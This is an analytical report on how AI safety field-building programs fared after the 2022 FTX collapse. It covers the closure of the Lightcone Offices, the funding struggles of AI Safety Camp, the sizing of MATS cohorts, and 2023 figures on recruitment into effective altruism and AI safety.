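Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related EA projects. In February 2023 Lightcone, led by LTFF manager Oliver Habryka, announced in LessWrong's *Open and Welcome Thread* (2023) that the office would close the next month. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) then reproduced the messages in which Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace had explained the decision to the office's users.

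Lightcone's office cost roughly $116,000 a month: $70,000 in rent, $35,000 in food and drink, $5,000 in contractors' time, and staff time worth about $75,000 a year. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be because Lightcone had started in a flexible WeWork space to test whether anyone wanted an office. It also rented a second floor for five or six months, and the team later put the total cost at closer to $3 million.

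About 100 people had more or less permanent access to the office, and 500 to 600 used it at some point. FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. MATS participants worked there in the summer of 2022, and one of them wrote in a reply to Habryka and Pace that talking to so many researchers had more than tripled how fast they learned about alignment. Lightcone also rented houses where visitors could stay for up to three weeks, and closed them as the leases ended.

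Lightcone's income fell, and it made large cuts after the collapse of the Future Fund, which had been one of its main funders in 2022. But a member of the team wrote that cost had little to do with closing the office, and that Open Philanthropy would probably have kept paying for it. The claim about Open Philanthropy was a guess, but a believable one, because Open Philanthropy went on to fund the office that many of the tenants moved to.

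One reader thought cost should have mattered more. He guessed that the office made 30 full-time workers more productive by the equivalent of 10 extra people, and argued that the same money could support 50 people in Europe who otherwise wouldn't work on existential risk. His figure for the cost, $185,000 a month, was too high because he had counted a year's staff time as a monthly expense. With the right figure, the money would have supported about 31 people, still three times his estimate of what the office added. The team member replied that it's easy to find 50 people who will take free money and much harder to get them to do specific, difficult work. He thought only a few MATS participants had written great posts on LessWrong. The reader's comparison works only if a new recruit in Europe gets about as much done as an established researcher in Berkeley, and the two disagreed about that.

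Pace's own reasons were partly practical. Lightcone was busy with another site, and he thought he needed to spend 20 to 50% of his week at the office to understand how it was working. An office was also hard to experiment with, because tenants expected to be given a desk and left alone. He had hoped people would start projects together, but he saw few new projects except between people who already had a long history. He also had the impression that many newcomers to EA wanted an interesting, well-paid job more than to solve the problem.

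Habryka had lost trust in the community the office served. He had always thought the office was valuable only if that community was roughly on track to solve important problems, and he now doubted that it was. The FTX collapse made his doubts much stronger, but he had already written a long list of worries in October 2022, a month before the collapse, when money was still plentiful.

### Whether recruiting people could do harm

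People who disagree about field-building usually disagree about how much good it does per dollar. Habryka thought it might make a catastrophe more likely.

Habryka believed that people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI had made more people excited about building it. He also worried that some safety research had made AI more profitable, such as work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He guessed that this work had removed an obstacle to selling language models and so brought a great deal of investment into AI.

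The argument also concerned the kind of people a rich and fashionable field attracts. Habryka thought that many alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate rather than solve its problems. When a reader asked how an office could contribute to another disaster like FTX, a different member of the Lightcone team described an unscrupulous leader who gains good standing in the community and uses it to recruit capable people who want to do good. An office that helped nearly everyone in good standing would also help such leaders, and would help people find jobs at the AI companies.

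Several readers disputed parts of this in the replies to Habryka and Pace. One guessed that only 10 to 20% of the field was mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate. Habryka said he would put all of DeepMind's safety work in that group. A DeepMind researcher called this "pretty wild" and listed his colleagues' work on deception, on supervising AI systems and on understanding how they work internally. He agreed that a good part of the work, especially his own, aimed to give the problem legitimacy, but thought this was worth doing. Another reader suggested that the two sides were counting different people, since the share looks larger if the field includes everyone who ever got an LTFF grant, or the Anthropic staff who make models more capable.

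Another reader thought Habryka meant that the community had brought advanced AI forward by more than a decade. Habryka put the probability of that at about 3%. A more optimistic reader, who had lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 80% to between 1 and 10%, thought the community's influence on AI had been strongly positive, so for him the same history counted in favor of field-building.

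An organizer from France asked why Lightcone hadn't simply stopped helping people who went to work at the AI companies. The people he recruited wanted to slow those companies down or work on alignment. Pace answered that Lightcone had set out to support the EA community as a whole and couldn't decide on its own who belonged. The exchange suggests that the harm from recruiting depends on whom a program selects and where they go next, which weakens the general argument against recruiting, but an office that had promised to serve everyone couldn't be selective in this way.

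The argument depends on how many recruits speed up dangerous AI development and how much damage each of them does. Suppose a program recruits ten people, of whom nine make AI safer and one speeds up dangerous development. The program does harm overall only if that one person does more than nine times as much damage as each of the others does good. If two of the ten speed up development, each needs to do more than four times as much. A founder of a leading AI company could easily do that much damage, so a program could do harm overall even if most of its recruits do useful safety work. But Habryka gave no estimate of either quantity, and he said he was quite uncertain. In September 2023, he wrote in the dialogue *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad* that his thinking had changed a lot since he closed the office.

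If he was right to worry, a fall in the number of people entering AI safety could have been good for the world in some cases. Counting entrants can't show whether it was, because every recruit counts as a gain.

### The offices that followed

The organizations that lost their desks soon found new workspace. According to one reply to Habryka and Pace, they raised the money for a new office within a few weeks from the same funders that supported Lightcone. FAR AI, one of the three main tenants of the Lightcone Offices, opened a coworking space called FAR Labs in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the offices closed. Open Philanthropy supported it with a $280,000 grant, according to Good Ventures.

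About six months later, FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reported about 30 members, mainly from four organizations. By December there were about 40, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). FAR AI ran the space at cost or a slight loss and wanted members to eventually cover its full cost.

Open Philanthropy's next grant to FAR Labs, which Good Ventures also records, was $1.7 million over three years. That is about $47,000 a month, or about 40% of what the Lightcone Offices had cost. FAR Labs also had about 40% as many regular members at the end of 2023, so the funder probably saved money mostly because the new office was smaller. The established organizations kept a place to work, while independent researchers and visitors were more likely to lose theirs, although Berkeley also had another shared office, Constellation.

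Lightcone put its effort into the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley that it had bought with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn. It had planned to move the office there, but instead turned the hotel into Lighthaven, a venue for conferences, retreats and training programs, including MATS. It has about 20,000 square feet of indoor space.

A reader later asked how Lighthaven could be a priority in 2025 if the offices might have done harm in 2023. The team replied in the discussion below Habryka and Pace's post that it now charged for most things, so guests had less reason to flatter their hosts. Lighthaven also had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, and hosted many events for people from neighboring communities. These differences address Habryka's worry about helping everyone indiscriminately. They do less about his worry that trained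 people will go on to speed up AI, since a program that pays for its space can still send graduates to AI companies.

Lighthaven didn't save Lightcone money, at least in its first years. Lightcone spent $7 million to $8 million on renovations and the purchase of a neighboring property, and lost about $1.5 million running the venue. It later estimated it was about $2.5 million worse off than if it had kept the old offices, assuming the property was worth the $20 million Lightcone owed on it. The team thought most buyers would value it at about $15 million, which would raise the difference to $7.5 million. The team also thought nobody would have taken the risk of funding Lighthaven without FTX. One of the field's main meeting places therefore exists partly because of the 2022 boom.

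### City groups

In 2023 the EA group in Berlin ran a hiring round for a paid community manager and chose its top candidates, but couldn't hire any of them because CEA wouldn't fund the post. Volunteers kept the group going. A former organizer, whom CEA had paid to run the group from 2019 to 2021, wrote that CEA had withdrawn money it had already committed. She had heard that CEA did this mainly because it had given city groups a lower priority after reports of sexual harassment in the EA community came out that February, rather than for financial reasons.

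CEA denied both claims. It said that in the autumn of 2022, before FTX collapsed, it had told the German organizers they could start hiring, but that funding wasn't guaranteed and the bar for another full-time post in Germany would be high. After the collapse, it warned them that funding had become less likely. CEA then decided the money would do more good in a new country or region, because it already paid for several groups in Germany. It said the harassment reports had nothing to do with the decision.

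CEA's account is the better evidence, since the former organizer was repeating what someone had told her and had no part in the hiring round. CEA's account also fits what it did elsewhere that year. But CEA had an obvious reason to reject the other explanation, and neither side published its messages about the funding. By CEA's account, the bar was already high when money was plentiful, so the lack of money made an uncertain post less likely but didn't fully decide the matter.

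In November 2023, Ben West listed a paid organizer in Boston among the things CEA would like to fund but had no budget for. The position would have cost $110,000, about what the Lightcone Offices had cost each month.

It's not clear how much either city lost. An organizer of another local group said a grant had paid someone to run it for about a year. The group held a few more events, but a year later he saw no appreciable difference in growth or attendance. He doubted that groups needed paid organizers until 50 to 100 people regularly came to events. His evidence comes from only one group, and he was already critical of such spending. Berlin's former organizer thought a city with hundreds of engaged members could justify at least a part-time post. The loss to AI safety would be smaller still, because city groups serve people interested in every EA cause.

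### The causes side by side

Two earlier cases, the AI Safety Field Building Hub and CEA's retreat grants, belong with these.

| Case | Part that money played | Other reasons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Field Building Hub | Main cause | None given | No direct successor |
| Paid organizer in Boston | Main cause | None given | Post left unfunded |
| Paid organizer in Berlin | Important, by CEA's account | CEA preferred a new country or region | Volunteers ran the group |
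| Atlas Fellowship | Ruled out growth | Weaker results than hoped; staff wanted to work on AI safety | No direct successor |
| CEA's retreat grants | One cause | CEA judged conferences better value | Other funders for some events |
| Lightcone Offices | Minor, by the team's account | Loss of trust; limits of running an office | FAR Labs; Lighthaven |

The two best-known closures, Atlas and the Lightcone Offices, are weak evidence that programs shut down for lack of money. Lightcone could probably have kept its office open, and Atlas could probably have continued at its old size. Money mattered most in the smaller cases, perhaps because a small project often has one funder and no reserves, while an organization that has raised millions has time to decide whether to continue.

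### Programs that never started

Closure announcements undercount the programs lost to a funding shortage because they omit those that never started. An established program such as AI Safety Camp has alumni and donors to tell when it runs short of money. Someone who wanted to start a course in spring 2023, but took another job after hearing that funders had become more selective, would have had no alumni or donors to tell.

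The posts in Berlin and Boston became public almost by accident. The former Berlin organizer mentioned hers in a discussion of how much money EA community-building had received over the years, and West mentioned Boston because he was asking for donations. There would be no public record of either post if Berlin's candidates had kept quiet and CEA had raised enough money elsewhere.

Planned growth is also easy to miss. If Atlas had planned to expand from 100 students a year to 300, its closure would have removed 100 existing places and prevented 200 new ones. Most people would count only the first 100 as a loss. But some of the missing programs would have failed, or would have drawn students and staff from programs that survived. A better count would start with the applications that funders turned down in 2022 and 2023, then check which of the proposed programs went ahead anyway.

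## What training programs reported

AI Safety Camp lost its paid staff in 2023, and two volunteers then ran its largest edition. The camp, which began in 2018, puts newcomers into small teams that spend about three months on a research project, usually alongside a degree or a job. Its first eight editions drew a total of 251 people in 74 teams, and the ninth drew 159 people.

### How AI Safety Camp ran out of money

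FTX money had paid for some of the camp's grants. After the exchange collapsed, the organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to pay it back, and in June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. These were probably the same money, since three salaries at $7,000 a month, the rate in the camp's later budget, come to $252,000 a year. The operations coordinator had to leave. The other two organizers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, decided to run one more edition without pay. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which they could spend only on participants' stipends.

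That edition began in January 2024. The same month, Remmelt and Linsefors warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024) that they couldn't afford to volunteer again and would not run a tenth edition without funding. A former participant had given €5,000. Five other donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund, which would return their money unless the total reached $28,000.

The organizers budgeted $58,000 for a cheap version of a future camp, nearly all of it to pay two people for four months. A full version, with three organizers and $185,000 in stipends, would cost $313,000.

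### More participants with fewer staff

The ninth edition had five times as many people as the average of the first eight. In January, the organizers gave a lower count of 130, which seems to exclude project leads.

AI Safety Camp could grow because its project leaders did much of the work. The organizers had previously spent more time sorting applications to join teams than on anything else, and they often couldn't tell whether an applicant had the skills for a particular project. Under the new format, the camp invited anyone with a research idea and some experience to apply to lead a project. The organizers helped each leader turn the idea into a plan. The leaders then reviewed the applications, chose their own teams and guided the work, so each extra participant took up very little of the organizers' time.

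The format also avoided the shortage of mentors that limited MATS. Linsefors argued that it's much easier to plan and lead one project than to be a good general mentor, so the camp could use project leads too inexperienced to mentor at MATS. The leads gave their time willingly because they got help with their own projects.

The organizers had already tried this format in the previous edition, so the frozen salaries didn't prompt it. A rise in applications didn't drive the growth either, since the camp counted 229 applications to join teams for 2022, 219 for 2023 and 222 for 2024. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, counted 52 participants in the 2023 edition. If his count is right, the camp took about 24% of its applicants that year and about 59% the next. A growth figure the camp published later implies about 245 applications for 2024, which would lower the second rate to about 53%.

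A program with no salaries was admitting more people while the LTFF was turning more away. Linsefors accepted that this lowered the average ability of participants. She wanted to give as many people as possible the chance to try AI safety work, including those whom more selective programs had wrongly rejected.

The shortage still left the volunteers with less time to examine proposals, and they turned down only a fifth of those for general safety research and a third of those for restricting AI development. Linsefors said that with more staff they could have helped leaders design better projects. The $58,000 budget for a future camp did not cover support for teams once they had started, or time to evaluate or improve the program.

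The camp had also stopped meeting in person, though this was because the pandemic forced the fourth edition online. The organizers said they might bring back in-person camps if they had enough money. Gavin Leech, who attended in 2018, thought the camp had helped him mainly by encouraging him to see himself as someone who could do this work. He guessed that such encouragement works 20 times better in person, but that only about a quarter of the people at his camp needed it.

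### Why funders declined

The camp needed $28,000 to keep going, which was less than the LTFF's average grant. A funder that believed in the camp could have covered that even in a bad year, so the refusals probably reflect doubts about the camp as well as a shortage of money.

The organizers thought the camp didn't suit Open Philanthropy. In early 2023 they sent it a brief request to replace the frozen FTX money, and it declined. They hadn't applied to its regular programs, because the camp had no link to a university and didn't select for unusually talented young people. Open Philanthropy therefore seems never to have assessed a full proposal from the camp before the 2024 warning. Ellen thought he had probably hurt the camp's chances by criticizing Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies. He had heard that another field-building group had to choose research topics that Open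 Philanthropy's staff liked, and said that he and Linsefors weren't prepared to do so. He conceded that they had spent little time explaining their views to funders.

The LTFF did assess one. Oliver Habryka looked at the projects and leaders planned for what he thought was the 2023 edition and was unexcited by almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He still thought well of the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but said the project leaders had become markedly worse. He gave the camp's past results less weight because the new format depended so heavily on those leaders.

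Linsefors later pointed out that Habryka turned against the camp just as funding for AI safety fell. A higher bar for funding may have made the refusal more likely, but Habryka's stated reason was a drop in quality, and he would probably have had the same doubts in a year with more funding.

Kwa thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. He argued that MATS had become more prestigious and would attract the best applicants. He found only two papers from the camp's projects since 2022, neither at a top conference. He also doubted Ellen's ability to recognize good research, because Ellen kept sharing essays by another writer that Kwa was 90% sure had no scientific merit.

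Lucius Bushnaq, who donated the €5,000, replied that the camp's list had only eight papers, going back to 2018. By these counts, the camp produced six papers in its first four years and two in the next two, or 1.5 a year and then one a year. That difference is too small to show a decline. Linsefors added that most of the camp's value came from what participants learned, and that many later published papers that weren't on the list.

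Ellen's views were harder to separate from the camp. He believes that nobody can make an AI with general human-level abilities safe, and he accepted only projects that aimed to stop or restrict AI development. Linsefors thought alignment was probably possible and chose the other projects, which made up most of the program. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, worried that newcomers doing advocacy under Ellen might make people who are concerned about AI safety look careless or uninformed, but he thought the camp was probably good overall. Ellen answered that he had carefully limited the scope of each project. One helped creative professionals use existing law against AI companies.

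In a later discussion, Habryka said Ellen was the main reason he wasn't supporting the camp. He said it would be slightly good if the camp closed and someone else took up its work, and that he had heard several people hesitate to take part because of Ellen. Linsefors doubted that many people stayed away for this reason, and said Ellen had not accepted any project that Linsefors would have rejected. Application numbers held steady through 2024 and then rose, which gives Linsefors some support, but they can't show whether the strongest candidates stayed away.

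Former participants mostly defended the camp. Bushnaq, by then at the safety organization Apollo Research, said that without it he might never have entered the field, and that MATS couldn't have replaced it for him. Marius Hobbhahn, an Apollo co-founder who had attended both programs, found MATS more useful but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. He thought the camp suited people still testing whether they liked the work. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS cost about $50,000, which would make the camp 17 to 83 times cheaper.

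These accounts of how the camp helped particular people are credible, and some of those people put their own money into it. But successful alumni have more reason to speak up than people who left the field. Linsefors mentioned one participant in the previous edition who regretted joining and would have learned more elsewhere. Most of the praise in this discussion also came from people who attended before the format changed, and Habryka already thought well of those earlier camps.

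### Arb's estimate of the camp's effect

The camp paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to find out how many researchers it had added to the field. Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp, and one of them, Misha Yagudin, wrote the report with Sam Holton, who led the investigation and had no connection to the camp. Arb let the organizers comment on a draft.

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024) combined a survey with a search of public records. They invited participants from every edition to answer the survey, and 24 did, about 10% of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, which would be 1.6% of all participants if it had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer.

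For the other method, they looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. The researchers then removed anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have started publishing anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Holton settled on a range of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

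The report's main estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher is the camp's yearly budget divided by the number of researchers it would add. The estimate assumes 100 participants a year and uses the organizers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year rather than what past camps had cost. The low figure comes from a $60,000 camp that adds five researchers, and the high figure comes from a $300,000 camp that adds ten.

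That range depends on the expensive camp converting twice as large a share of its participants as the cheap one. This could be true, since stipends and support should help, but Arb had no evidence for it. Other combinations of the same numbers give costs from $6,000 to $60,000. With the survey's minimum conversion rate of 1.6%, the cost would be $37,500 to $187,500.

At Arb's rate of 5 to 10%, the ninth edition would have added 8 to 16 researchers, roughly the number the field would have lost if the volunteers had given up in June 2023. The real number might be lower, because the people Arb tracked had attended smaller camps under the old format. Because the evaluation covered those earlier camps, it doesn't address Habryka's main objections, which were to the projects and leaders of the newer ones.

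The study also had no comparison group of similar people who didn't attend. Everyone who applied was already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have entered the field through another program. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate together. Arb had partly addressed this by basing its main estimate on three consecutive online camps.

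Other readers questioned what Arb counted. Kwa wanted to know the total value of the research that alumni produced, because a few researchers probably account for most of it. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said that much of his program's value came from speeding up people who would have entered the field anyway, which Arb's method leaves out. Some of the camp's alumni describe this benefit. JJ Hepburn, who attended the third camp, thought it brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months, and Ariel Gil, who attended the eighth, estimated a gain of a year or more.

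One reader asked how the camp compared with the programs in the Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model. Holton first calculated that the camp added 333 quality-adjusted years of research per million dollars, assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and worked for ten years. Joel Becker replied that this ignored the Center's 20% yearly discount, and that the Center counts a research engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then reduced his figure to about 75, and noted that a three-year delay before a newcomer started work would halve it. The 75 figure is between the Center's figures for a student group at a top university (140) and the Atlas Fellowship (4.7). Using Arb's lower cost of $12,000 per researcher would raise it to about 190 before any delay.

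### The camp after its warning

AI Safety Camp continued after its ninth edition and reported raising $103,000 over the following year: $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The organizers had to ask Manifund for two more weeks to avoid canceling. The Survival and Flourishing Fund itself gave no main grant. It told the organizers that about 100 projects had applied and that money had become tighter since Open Philanthropy stopped funding the rationalist community around LessWrong.

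The tenth AI Safety Camp ran from January to April 2025 with 32 projects. It received 405 applications, 65% more than the year before, even though donors remained hesitant. AI Safety Camp (2025) reported that the projects led to published papers, follow-up grants and some full-time jobs in AI safety.

The next appeal did worse: Ellen asked for up to $300,000 in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* and raised $45,115. That was just over the $40,000 he needed to pay two organizers and run 25 projects, with no new money for stipends. Linsefors stepped back, though she said she was just tired of organizing and still thought the camp was great. Robert Kralisch took charge of the research projects.

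Austin Chen, who gave $1,000, said he didn't give more because he had no firsthand knowledge of the camp, disliked the campaign to stop AI, and didn't understand why other donors weren't interested. He also wondered whether the lack of money was driving organizers away and their departure was discouraging donors. Bushnaq, who gave $5,500, thought the usual funders had underrated the camp since its first edition, when many people saw no need to train AI safety researchers.

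The Survival and Flourishing Fund later offered to match donations, up to $110,000. Donors had given $20,000 towards that when AI Safety Camp reported on its next edition, scheduled for January to April 2026 (AI Safety Camp, 2025). It said it had accepted 19 of 31 research proposals and doubled its projects on stopping or pausing AI to 10, for a total of 29 projects, more than the 25 it had promised.

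By then the organizers were already raising money for a twelfth edition. AI Safety Camp put the basic cost at $126,000, which would cover salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Ellen's *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* shows that in late January 2026, with 41 days left in the Manifund campaign, nobody had pledged anything towards the $20,000 minimum. The camp has outlasted its 2024 warning by at least two years, but it has never got back to having salaries for three staff secured a year ahead, as it did before FTX collapsed.

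### MATS turned people away too

MATS was much better funded than AI Safety Camp, but it also said money limited its size in 2023. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 461 people applied for the summer round. MATS accepted 69 for a month of online training, and 60 went on to eight weeks of research under 15 mentors. Fifty of the 60 worked in person in Berkeley.

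Open Philanthropy gave three grants totaling $1,240,840, or about $21,000 per scholar, to AI Safety Support, an organization that worked with MATS, for this round. It made a separate grant through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In April 2023 it also gave the AI company Conjecture $245,000 for its work with MATS (Open Philanthropy, *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, 2023).

The way MATS allocated scholars to mentors supports its claim that it was short of money. It asked each mentor how many scholars they would take at most, then assigned the places it could afford where it expected an additional scholar to do the most good. A less experienced mentor might therefore get only one. If mentors' time had been the only limit, MATS could have given every mentor as many suitable scholars as they wanted.

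MATS still said its main limit was mentors' time, and one mentor found no applicant good enough. More money would have added some places in 2023, but not enough for all of the nearly 400 people MATS rejected.

The next round, in the winter of 2023–24, was about the same size. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan et al., 2024) reports 429 applicants and 63 scholars, and says that MATS couldn't admit as many scholars as the mentors would have liked. MATS also lacked the money to give a programming test to more than 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants for engineering-heavy research, so mentors had to sort through the applications themselves to decide who got one.

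MATS made room for more people by paying them less. In 2022, it advertised $16,000 for eight weeks of research, or about $50 an hour for full-time work. It paid scholars $40 an hour in summer 2023 and $30 that winter. Before the second cut, MATS surveyed its alumni. 35% said they would have taken part for free, and the new rate of $4,800 a month would have satisfied 85% of those surveyed. MATS pointed out that the survey couldn't include people deterred by low pay, and it had heard of one person who didn't apply because of it.

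MATS said the lower rate made room for about 18 more scholars, which seems slightly high. The money that paid 63 people $30 an hour would have paid 47 people $40 an hour, or 16 fewer, and each extra person also needed office space and often housing. Still, the cut probably preserved about a quarter of the places. The number of scholars alone doesn't show the funding shortage, because the scholars absorbed it through lower pay.

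MATS asked the winter scholars what they would most likely have done without the program. Twenty-four percent said they would have done alignment research on their own, 13% would have done it with a mentor, and 21% would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. More than a third would have worked on alignment anyway, though probably with less help. These shares may not apply to rejected applicants, who may have had weaker alternatives.

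Over the winter round, scholars came to see most obstacles to an alignment career as smaller, but funding as a bigger one. Kidd gave more encouraging figures in January 2024, saying that 63% of past scholars had sought funding for at least four more months of independent research and that 85% of those had received it. He thought the field as a whole lacked training and mentors more than money.

Kidd's view fits with MATS's complaint about its budget. MATS spent its money on training, so its shortage of money could partly explain the field's shortage of training. The limit on MATS eased in later years, and by 2026 a cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

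### Courses and bootcamps

BlueDot Impact's introductory course affects the total number of participants more than any research program does, because its 342 places in 2022 were more than twice as many as AI Safety Camp's largest edition had. A 20% change in BlueDot's intake would have added or removed about 68 people, more than a whole round of MATS. But most BlueDot students were at an earlier stage than MATS scholars, so losing one is a smaller loss to the field.

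Several other programs offered steps between an introductory course and MATS. ARENA teaches the engineering skills for safety research, SPAR matches part-time participants with research mentors, and ML4Good runs short residential bootcamps. These programs and AI Safety Camp partly served different people. Hobbhahn thought ARENA, like MATS, suited people with more experience than the camp's typical participant. Tristan Williams, who led a project at the camp, doubted that SPAR would have let him lead a project, because he had an idea but little experience.

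Two programs from 2022 did not return. One was the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Scholars. The Future Fund, which had paid for it, closed a few months after the program finished. Open Philanthropy gave the Center $5.2 million in November 2022, and another summer at the old budget would have cost only 6% of that. The program may have ended for lack of money, if the Center was not free to spend the grant this way, or because the Center preferred other work.

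The other was Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp, MLAB. Some of its participants later went to MATS, according to Kidd, so it had been a useful step towards research. Redwood could probably have afforded another bootcamp, since it received a $10.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022. It is unclear how much tighter funding influenced either decision.

In the table below, BlueDot's figure is for places offered, the one for ML Safety Scholars is for students who finished, and the others are for participants. The table leaves out an additional winter round that MATS ran at the start of 2023. A dash marks a missing figure.

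| Program | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's alignment course | 342 | — | — |
| AI Safety Camp | — | 52 (Kwa's count) | 159 |
| MATS | — | 60 (summer round) | 63 (winter round) |
| ML Safety Scholars | 63 | Did not run | Did not run |
| Redwood Research's bootcamp | — | Did not run | Did not run |
| ARENA | — | — | — |
| SPAR | — | — | — |
| ML4Good | — | — | — |

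## Whether fewer people entered the field

The number of people a training program admits depends on its money and mentors as well as on how many people want to join the field. If the 2023 cuts reduced the number of people entering the field, introductory courses and events should also have drawn fewer people in 2023, training programs should have received fewer applications in late 2023 and 2024, and employers should have hired fewer newcomers from about 2025.

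The number of people also shrinks at each step. Suppose 1,000 people a year take an introductory course, 200 of them apply for training a year later, and 50 have a job in the field a year after that. If a fifth fewer people take the course in 2023, there are 200 fewer participants that year, 40 fewer applicants in 2024, and 10 fewer hires in 2025, a drop too small for any count of the field to detect.

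A selective program can stay full even when fewer people apply. MATS had nearly seven applicants for every place in summer 2023, so it could have lost a fifth of them and still filled the program, perhaps with slightly weaker people. Applications are therefore a better measure of a decline than filled places. Applications to MATS and AI Safety Camp held roughly steady into 2024, and the camp's then rose. But people who fail to get a place often apply elsewhere or try again, so applications can rise partly because places are scarce.

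### What fell and what held in 2023

In October 2023, a CEA staff member published growth figures for 14 EA and related projects. The staff member projected the figures to the end of the year from August data.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 (projected) | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People taking CEA's online introductory course | 1,026 | 1,402 | 1,155 | −18% |
| EA Newsletter subscribers | 54,285 | 59,538 | 58,780 | −1% |
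| Calls with 80,000 Hours' career advisers | 831 | 1,425 | 1,460 | +2% |
| Applications to Open Philanthropy's fellowship for student organizers | — | 265 | 280 | +6% |
| 80,000 Hours newsletter subscribers | 172,015 | 279,409 | 487,472 | +74% |
| Clicks on vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board | 163,163 | 317,348 | 600,664 | +89% |
| Applications to the LTFF | 391 | 824 | 1,045 | +27% |
| Popular LessWrong posts about AI | 227 | 552 | 1,113 | +102% |
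| Monthly views of Wikipedia's pages on AI safety and AI risk | 9,916 | 9,032 | 28,252 | +213% |

Attendance at EA conferences was also on course to fall by about a fifth. The general EA programs shrank or stayed the same size, while interest in AI risk grew quickly. Even the online introductory course, which had one of the clearest declines, was 13% larger than in 2021.

The compiler combined ten measures of people's first contact with EA and related ideas into a weighted average, which rose 30% in 2023 after rising 73% in 2022. Nearly half the weight was on 80,000 Hours' newsletter and website. Without those two measures, and with the same relative weights on the rest, the average falls about 2%. All of the 2023 growth in the average therefore came from 80,000 Hours, which advertised and had three full-time staff working on outreach.

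The compiler warned readers not to draw strong conclusions. Many figures were rough, and some projections extrapolated from the trend up to mid-August, before most universities had started their autumn term. The list mixed running totals, such as newsletter subscribers, with yearly counts, such as people taking a course. It also left out every program that started after the beginning of 2022, including most of the AI safety student groups, so it probably missed some of the growth in AI-specific recruitment.

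In a second compilation from the same month, an anonymous forum user was much gloomier, seeing a "worrisome deterioration". The EA Newsletter had gained about 290 subscribers a month from mid-2020 until FTX collapsed, and then lost about 150 a month. Fewer people were reading EA's main introductory web page than at any time since 2017, although that decline may have begun in early 2022.

A staff member at 80,000 Hours thought the trend looked more like a return to normal growth. Her organization's web traffic, new newsletter subscribers and applications for career advice had dipped in the first half of 2023, but its figures were better overall. The anonymous compiler replied that several series had fallen after a long rise, which isn't normal growth.

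Both had a point, because 2022 was an unusual baseline. A bestselling book about longtermism brought many visitors to EA's website that autumn, and then the scandal brought more. The homepage had about 90,000 views in November 2022, over a fifth of that year's total, and many of those visitors had presumably come to read about the fraud. The online course is a better guide to recruitment because it takes weeks, and few people would spend that long on it only because they were curious about the scandal.

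Later figures support the more pessimistic account for general EA programs. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) says engagement with its programs declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25% in 2025. That year, 769 people completed its online courses, up from 561, and by early 2026 its newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers. Some of the percentages CEA published don't match its own counts, though the direction of change is still clear. For example, it lists growth of 209% in graduates of introductory courses at one set of university groups, but the number rose from 113 to 235, an increase of 108%.

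The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) wasn't pursuing growth in 2024, so some of that year's decline would probably have happened even with more money. CEA described the push for growth it began in 2025 as the first concerted effort of its kind since FTX collapsed.

### The scandal and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Field-builders lost a major funder, effective altruism became associated with a famous fraud, and millions of people got a reason to think about advanced AI. Any change in the number of people entering the field in 2023 could have come from all three.

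Comparing general EA programs with AI-specific ones shows the combined effect of the scandal and ChatGPT, but not the effect of the funding shortage, which cancels out if it was the same for both. Suppose both kinds of program lost 10% of their newcomers to the shortage, EA programs lost another 10% to the scandal, and AI programs gained 60% from ChatGPT. EA programs would shrink by 20% and AI programs would grow by 50%, a gap of 70 percentage points. If both had instead lost 30% to the shortage, EA programs would shrink by 40% and AI programs would grow by 30%, and the gap would still be 70 points.

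The comparison controls for funding only if both kinds of program were cut equally. Some grant records are weak evidence that general programs lost more money. If they did, part of the gap comes from funding, but nobody knows how much. The comparison also assumes that the two kinds of program recruit separately, but a student who learns about AI through ChatGPT may join an EA group because there is no AI safety group on campus.

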